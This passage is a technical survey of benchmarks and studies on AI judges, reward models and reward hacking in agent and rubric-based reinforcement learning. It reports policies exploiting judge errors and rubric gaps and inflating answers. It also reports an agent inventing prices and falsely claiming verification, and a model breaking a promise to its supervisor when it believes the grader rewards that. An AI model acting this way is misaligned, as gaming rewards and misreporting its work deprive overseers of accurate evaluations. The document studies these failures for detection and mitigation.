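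Neither project tests whether changing the rationale changes the score. TraceLift uses a similar method to calculate uplift, removing the planner's reasoning and measuring the effect on the executor's answer, but this provides no evidence about why a judge gave a particular score.

A similar test would be possible with Agent-RRM because it writes its analysis before its score. An auditor could edit the analysis of the Tunguska attempt to say that the agent had checked Britannica, then let the model continue from there and see whether the score changes. Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), addresses the separate question of whether a judge scores trajectories correctly.

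## Plan-RewardBench: testing judges on whole trajectories

A judge such as Agent-RRM can train an agent well only if it scores trajectories correctly. Plan-RewardBench, which researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba released in April 2026, tests how well judges do this with 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge must pick the better one.

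### Good trajectories and near misses

| Family | Pairs | The better trajectory | A typical flaw in the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Promptly refuses a harmful request | Helps with the request |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that it lacks the right tool | Claims to have used a tool it never called |
| Complex planning | 484 | Finishes every part of the task and reuses earlier results | Repeats calls or leaves something out |
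| Error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes it | Repeats the failed call unchanged |

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by a range of models, including any mistakes they made. The rest contain deliberate changes. Some changes follow fixed rules, such as altering a budget figure. For others, a language model made the agent's text in a good trajectory slightly worse, without changing the tool calls or results.

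The labels also come mainly from language models. A panel of these models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, sometimes only a point apart. Two people then compared the trajectories in 291 of the pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports that the two people agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it doesn't report how often they agreed with the models' labels.

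In one error-recovery pair, the agent has to draw a rectangle and return the image:

| Stage | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| First try | Omits the color's transparency value and gets an error | Sends a malformed request and gets an error |
| Correction | Adds the value, and the drawing succeeds | Fixes the request, and the drawing succeeds |
| Fetching the image | Requests the image again | Gets a heading with no image, then repeats the same request |
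| Closing message | "Here is the PNG image" | Says that the drawing succeeded but the image data is incomplete |

The labeling model criticized the rejected agent for repeating the image request without trying another tool, but still gave the trajectory 4 out of 5.

This label is questionable because, in the published trace, the image tool's first reply to the preferred agent is also a heading with nothing after it. The trace is abridged, so the image may have been cut. If the image really was missing, the label ranks an agent that announced a nonexistent image above one that reported the problem.

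### How often judges choose correctly

Plan-RewardBench tested 21 judges. Scalar reward models scored each trajectory in a pair separately. General language models and generative reward models, which are language models trained for judging, read both trajectories and wrote a critique along with their choice. These models judged each pair twice, once in each order. Random guessing would score 50%.

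| Accuracy (%) | Type | Planning | Recovery | Safety | Tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Language model | 74.1 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Language model | 65.6 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 64.0 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Language model | 73.5 | 74.9 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 69.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
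| Inf-ORM-70B | Scalar | 72.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

The planning column averages four subsets, which together make up four-sevenths of the overall score. This weighting helps Qwen-Plus, which had the highest overall score but did little better than guessing on safety. The best scalar model came within a point of Qwen-Plus.

The safety results need some caution because they come from only 51 pairs. The rejected trajectories in this family are also nearly twice as long on average as the preferred ones, which would give an advantage to a judge biased toward shorter trajectories. The labels came from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the related models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash led on safety and tools respectively. Some of their lead may reflect similarities in how they and the labeling models judge.

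The effect of length depends on whether it is measured in tokens or turns. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. But no single trajectory reaches 30,000 tokens, so only a pair of long trajectories can exceed 32,000, and there are probably few such pairs. Language models scored 60.2% on trajectories of up to five turns and 65.8% on those of more than 30, while scalar models fell from 56.8% to 52.0%.

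Many of the judges' mistakes came from rewarding activity. They often preferred an agent that called irrelevant tools to one that answered directly, and they gave credit for retries that repeated the failed call exactly. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to make pointless tool calls. Weaker judges favored agents that completed the user's original request after the user had changed it. On safety, judges sometimes overlooked a harmful last step after a long run of helpful ones, or preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools to one that refused on principle.

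An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among attempts. The researchers had an agent try each task in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard four times. Choosing an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3%, Qwen-Plus's choices gave 55.1%, and perfect choices would have given 61.5%. Qwen-Plus, which had 70% accuracy on pairs, thus achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

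### An older test and two newer ones

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,136 pairs of single steps rather than whole trajectories. The steps test perception (such as finding a button on a screen), planning and safety. The benchmark dates from June 2025 and tested mostly 2024 models, so its scores are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

| Accuracy (%) | Perception | Planning | Safety | Average over seven tasks |
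|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4 | 69.6 | 37.7 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 71.2 | 22.4 | 57.9 |

The strongest models usually chose the less safe action. In web tasks with malicious pop-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the safer response only 15% of the time. The best safety score, 51.9%, came from a small model that was close to guessing. Men and colleagues selected pairs that were moderately or very difficult for three other small models, which probably lowered the scores.

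For long trajectories, the better evidence is from October 2026. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people write pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions produces a failure that looks like finished work, such as a logo with a pentagon where the user asked for a triangle. The median item has 121 steps. These are the results on the 528 hardest items:

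| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, inspecting the recording with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.5, given everything at once | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, inspecting the recording with tools | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given everything at once | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge overall and scored 92.6% on the easier items. Qwen did worse with tools, though its two setups also differed in other ways. The averages don't show that GPT-5.5 with tools would discard many good trajectories, while Qwen without tools would reward many bad ones. Since people made the recordings, the test doesn't cover typical agent failures such as getting stuck in a loop.

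A judge that sees only the final reply can appear to detect faults that are invisible to it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted one fault into each of a set of correct customer-service trajectories, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. The refund fault resembles attempt B in the airline example, where the agent booked without permission. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original trajectories just as often.

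When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check every step, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct trajectories, but it caught only 9 of 50 false promises in the final reply.

### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough for training

Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, a judge can have a small average error and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, and two judges score them as follows:

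| Attempt | Correct score | Correct advantage | Judge X's score | Advantage from X | Judge Y's score | Advantage from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.47 | −1.16 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.39 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.47 | −1.16 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.67 | −1.16 |

Judge X's average error is only 0.04, but it reverses the whole update. Judge Y's error is five times as large and does no harm, because it is the same for every attempt.

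Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOmnia*, a July 2026 report from Huawei on training general-purpose agents, propose choosing a reward model by five measures that address this problem:

- **Criteria.** They calculate accuracy separately for simple and difficult criteria, so that easy format checks can't hide failures on complex procedures.
- **Ranking.** The score is $\frac{1}{2}(1+\bar\tau)$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average of Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between two rankings. The score is 1 if the judge orders every group correctly and 0 if it reverses every group.
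- **Direction.** This measure combines two error rates: how often an attempt that deserves a positive advantage gets a negative one, and how often the opposite happens.
- **Size.** The score is $\max\big(0,\ 1-\text{mean}[(\hat A-A)^2]/\text{Var}[A]\big)$, where $A$ is the correct advantage and $\hat A$ the judge's. It falls if the judge exaggerates small differences or shrinks large ones.
- **Consistency.** The score is 1 minus four times the average variance when the judge scores the same trajectory repeatedly.

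Judge X would score zero on ranking, direction and size, but it could score a perfect 1 on consistency by making the same mistakes every time. The overall score is a weighted sum, but a reward model must also reach a minimum on each measure, so a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another.

The training in *AgentOmnia* used rewards of 0 or 1 and eight attempts per task, so one judging mistake can matter a lot. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage should be zero, but if the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.47 and the others get −0.35. A judge that rejects 90% of failures, as GPT-5.5 did on the hardest AgentHorizon items, would pass at least one of the eight about 57% of the time if its errors were independent. At Qwen's rejection rate of 61.5%, the figure would be 98%. Judges probably make similar errors on similar attempts, which would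 make groups with a wrongly passed attempt less common.

Jiang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 53,000 example trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks.

| Score (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OmniaBench, challenging tasks | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| DeepPlanning | 5.0 | 16.3 |
| VitaBench | 21.3 | 37.6 |
| Average | 22.9 | 41.7 |

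The model improved most on OmniaBench, which uses the same task classification as the training data, but it also improved on the three outside benchmarks. It is unclear how much the choice of reward model contributed, because Jiang and colleagues don't report the reward model's scores on the five measures or compare it with one chosen by accuracy alone.

They also had a language model review suspicious trajectories with high rewards. In one, the agent invented grocery prices and falsely claimed to have verified the total. The five measures can miss a case like this. Consistency tests only whether a judge repeats its own scores, and the other four compare the judge with reference judgments, which may use criteria that are too lenient.

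### Choices and reasons

None of these benchmarks fully grades the judge's rationale. Plan-RewardBench scores only the choice, although its language-model judges also write critiques, and judges in Agent-RewardBench give only a choice. Lù and colleagues collect a rationale but score only the verdict and the type of failure. Mohammadi comes a little closer by checking whether the judge names the faulty step. The judge that checked every step named the correct step for 84% of the faults it detected, but it could still have misdescribed the fault.

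Human reviewers did grade written critiques of agents' steps for Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, a dataset from June 2026. Language models reviewed customer-service and coding trajectories step by step, explaining any error they found. The reviewers then assessed 1,131 of these critiques:

| Reviewer's verdict | GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | Qwen3-235B | All |
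|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right step, good explanation | 250 | 157 | 148 | 555 |
| Right step, poor explanation | 112 | 109 | 68 | 289 |
| No error at that step | 68 | 187 | 32 | 287 |

Even when a judge had found a real error, its explanation was wrong or inadequate about a third of the time. A developer who checked only whether the judge had flagged the right step would have missed these faulty explanations. Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge was right about the location 88% of the time and about the reason 65% of the time. The pooled counts give slightly lower figures for Qwen3-235B, 87% and 60%.

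The reviewers didn't look for errors that every judge had missed, and they labeled whether each critique was sound, not whether it was faithful. But the results are directly relevant to Agent-RRM, which learned from critiques by GPT-OSS-120B. In *Counsel*, 58% of that model's critiques at high reasoning effort were right about both the step and the reason, compared with 35% at low effort. Agent-RRM's teacher worked from different instructions and reviewed whole trajectories, so its error rate may differ, but its critiques need the same kind of check.

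## The Scale AI experiment: how models exploit itemised rewards

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Researchers at the data company Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained policies with rubrics and had a panel of stronger judges check the credit the policies earned. The tasks were medical and scientific questions with single written answers, not agent work.

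The main policy model was Qwen2.5-7B. The team trained it with GRPO four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each field. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, whose critiques were used to train Agent-RRM. For each criterion in a question's rubric, the judge wrote a short rationale and then a yes or no.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

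### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the team compared the policy's answers to 300 test questions with its answers at the previous check. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't before. The new credit is wrong if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credit, by weight, that is wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

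where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the records for two successive checks are:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before | Training judge, now | Panel members accepting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest | 3 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Recommends ice and says how long to apply it | 4 | no | yes | 0 |
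| Lists three signs of a fracture | 5 | no | yes | 3 |
| Warns against heat | 3 | no | yes | 1 |

The new credits have a total weight of 12. Only the credit for ice is wrong, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. Under a majority rule, the credit for the heat criterion would also count as wrong, and the rate would be 58%.

The four training runs produced these rates:

| Exploitation rate | Weak judge | Strong judge |
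|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Part of the increase may come from a lack of real improvements left to make. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, it earns fewer new credits legitimately, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. The scores are clearer evidence of harm. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

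The policy's score declined similarly on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The team describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but the published scores give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy's score on this test overall.

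The panel isn't a perfect reference either. On about 3,200 expert labels in each field, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The strong training judge scored 80 in both fields, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel's members therefore matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did, so some of the strong judge's credits that were counted as wrong may have been right. The team also trained each configuration only once.

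### What the judges' rationales revealed

The exploitation rate shows how much credit is wrong but not why. To find out, the team collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's rationale for accepting it and the panel's three rationales for rejecting it. It then wrote one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce, leaving out the medical or scientific subject. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main kinds of failure:

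| Failure | Share | How it could happen with the ankle rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The answer recommends ice but gives no time limit |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to keep the ankle cool, and the judge infers a warning against heat |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer lists signs of a bad sprain instead of a fracture |

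The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and changed little during training.

This is direct evidence that rationales can help an auditor. Yes/no verdicts alone would have identified the disputed criteria, but the rationales let the team group thousands of disputes by cause. A developer could respond by splitting compound criteria, so that recommending ice and stating a time limit earn separate credit.

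However, the panel found the wrong credits by having three frontier models grade every answer, not from the rationales. An auditor with only the training judge's record would see an acceptance and a supporting reason for every wrong credit. Careful reading might expose some partial matches, such as a rationale that mentions ice but no time limit. The auditor would have to read the answer as well to catch an inferred claim.

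GPT-5.4 didn't see the answers when it diagnosed the failures. It was also told to find a structural cause, on the assumption that the judge had been fooled, so it could have described a careless slip as systematic. That may be one reason the mix varied so little. The exercise didn't test whether the rationales were faithful, since nobody changed a stated reason to see if the verdict changed.

### When the rubric leaves something out

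A policy can also exploit gaps in the rubric itself. To separate this problem from judge error, the team compared the answers of the policy trained with the strong medical judge with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it rated overall quality without the rubric.

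They also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Criteria that call for a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

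An itemised score can mislead developers about safety. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

The fall in factual correctness was measured on a scale that counts errors, so a long answer can score lower than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims is true. When the policy met more of the criteria that reward adding content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The panel's instructions also favoured a short, accurate answer over a long one with several mistakes. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

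Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in the overall rating. In a comparison that used GPT-5.4 alone, the rating fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. After science training, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The team didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubric's imbalance and the decline is only a correlation.

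### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Since a frontier panel is expensive, the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big].$$

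Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer written with the rubric, and the log-probabilities are averaged per token. $\Delta$, which the team calls the self-internalization gap, is normally negative because the answers are less likely without the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, $\Delta$ moves toward zero.

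The rubric-guided answers make a useful target because the panel rates them much higher. The untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions when it could read the rubric, about twice the weak-judge run's best score without it.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. With the weak judges, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising. A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training.

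But $\Delta$ can't reveal what the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end, even though the final policy lost to the untrained model on overall quality. It also doesn't show which criterion the policy is exploiting, and an auditor needs access to the policy's probabilities to calculate $\Delta$.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same weaknesses to exploit at every training step. Shan and Shao compare this kind of reward hacking to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI project, adapts a standard remedy for overfitting. At each step, the method ignores a random share of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. It scores all attempts at the same question on the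 same subset of criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate test questions. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600. A criterion counts as over-credited if GPT-4o mini accepts it and Claude rejects it.

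| | Claude's score at its peak (%) | Claude's score, late (%) | Criteria over-credited, late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score ten points higher than the late average with dropout, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that peak has arrived.

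The medical gains are also less certain than they look. Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout setting twice on a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine and got late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. The full rubric had given 23.2%, so the second run showed no benefit. This kind of variation is less likely to explain the seven-point gain in science, though that gain comes from a single run.

In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than using the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most was worse still, with a late score of 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest this weighting puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

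Dropout makes a reward slightly harder to recompute, because an auditor needs to know which criteria counted at each step. In this implementation, the question's identifier and the step number determine the subset of criteria, so an auditor can reproduce it. The judge still grades every criterion, so developers can log the full score without extra grading.

### Finding reward hacking in the logs

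Developers may also want to search existing logs for signs of exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could estimate when the policy began to exploit it.

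The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. It did so as early as step 68 when the feature was a warm closing remark, but only after step 450 when the feature was self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus sooner for features that already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

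The team then built an agent to find when the hacking began. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the judge's rationales. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut the model may be using, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and searched more closely where the count rose.

| Detector | Runs detected | Total timing error (steps) |
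|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| General coding agent with the same underlying model | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Monitor that reads each sampled step separately | 3 of 6 | 217, over three runs |

Most of the specialised agent's error came from one run in which the shortcut spread gradually, so its starting point was debatable. Each search cost about five cents.

The agent was less reliable at explaining problems than at estimating when they began. In one run, the policy had learned to end answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent found that pattern and estimated its start to within five steps, but labeled the problem "length inflation". An auditor would still need to read the examples behind the alert.

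A human auditor can use the same method by choosing a suspected shortcut, measuring its frequency at widely spaced checkpoints and reading closely where it rises. Wang and colleagues note that the latest high-scoring answers show only that a habit exists. The planted shortcuts were fairly visible, and each run had only one. Mistakes such as accepting half of a requirement may leave no obvious pattern in the wording. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the method raises false alarms.

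### Policies that act on what they think the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a reward without representing the grader, for example by learning that long answers score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

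Telling a model what the grader rewards is an unreliable test because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The team at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one coding style while users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

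They applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer agent tasks.

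The same method can test honesty. In one agent task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Copy taught that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late model was therefore more honest than the other when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite.

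To check the method, the team tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The o3 results come from one training run and don't show whether itemised rewards make reward-seeking more or less likely.

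Reward-seeking is difficult to audit because an honest policy and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while the grader rewards honesty. Their scores would match, and a judge could write the same true rationale for both. The policy's reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts on tasks designed to detect it. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also act on beliefs about graders without writing them down.

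## RationaleRM: right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better answer for a reason that has little to do with quality, such as formatting. RationaleRM, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026, measures how closely a judge's reasons match those people gave for the same choice, then uses the match as a training reward. The data are all pairs of single answers, not agent trajectories.

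### Turning comments into a checklist

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which reviewers compare two answers and explain their preference. GPT-5 rewrites the reviewers' comments as a checklist of separate points, keeping specific criticisms, merging duplicates, and dropping vague remarks and points on which the reviewers disagree. The researchers read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the original comments. The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points.

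The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, usually five of them, before giving its verdict. A second language model then compares the two lists, a procedure called MetaJudge. It scores each pairing of a human point with a judge's reason from 0 to 1. A reason that identifies the same fault in the same place gets 1, while a vague one such as "better plot" gets 0. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

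$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human point $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing of points with reasons, $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. A judge that gives five reasons can't score above 5/7, or 71%, when there are seven human points.

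### One advertisement, two judges

In one example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". Answer A contains four slogans with hashtags. Answer B contains three, labeled in a heading as fewer than 100 characters. The human reviewers preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
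|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Matched | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 | 0/4 |

o3-mini praised B's emoji and clear labels. It also gave B credit for mentioning the limit in its heading, without checking whether either answer kept to it.

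The human checklist is also debatable. The user didn't say whether the limit was in words or characters, and answer A has fewer than 100 words in total. If the limit was in characters, A's slogans exceed it only if the hashtags count. A judge that explained this would be making a reasonable argument but would get no credit for the third point.

### Nineteen judges

Wang and colleagues compared 19 models. The strongest, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well behind on reasons. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their reasons.

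It is hard to know how bad 40% is, because two groups of people might also give different reasons for the same preference, and the study has no human score for comparison.

The paper calls the failure "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. These experiments don't show an intent to deceive. o3-mini is taking a shortcut when it relies on a heading instead of counting characters.

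The measurements are at least repeatable. When the researchers replaced the matching model with DeepSeek-R1, the scores barely changed ($R^2 = 0.983$). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But replacing the matching model doesn't test the checklists, since both versions used the same ones. The matching model also receives only the two lists, not the answers, so it can't check whether an unmatched reason is true.

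### Making reasons part of the reward

Most judges of this kind train on verdicts alone. With only two answers to choose from, a judge can easily be right by luck, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it happened to write. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* instead multiplies two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the judge chooses the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is average precision, a measure borrowed from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

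$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k \cdot I(k),$$

where $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge matches two of them:

| Position of the matching reasons | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | (1/1 + 2/3)/4 | 0.42 |
| Fourth and fifth | (1/4 + 2/5)/4 | 0.16 |

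A false reason therefore lowers the reward if a match comes after it, but not if it is at the end of the list, and training doesn't limit the list to five reasons. Someone recomputing the reward would also need to know how the code treats partial matches, because the formula counts each reason as either a match or not.

Because the scores are multiplied, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or none of the reasons match. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, so a judge can evidently learn to write the reasons people would write without basing its verdicts on them.

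### What the training changed

The team trained two Qwen3 judges with GRPO, once with each reward. The accuracy figures below are for the larger, 30-billion-parameter judge.

| (%) | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25 | 21 | 37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
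| Accuracy, JudgeBench | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Verdict-only training made the judge's reasons less like people's. The combined reward produced a large improvement on HelpSteer3, which supplied the training data, but hardly any on creative writing, where it mostly prevented a decline.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence of better judgement because the judge didn't train on either benchmark. The smaller judge improved even more on JudgeBench, from 70.0% to 79.1%.

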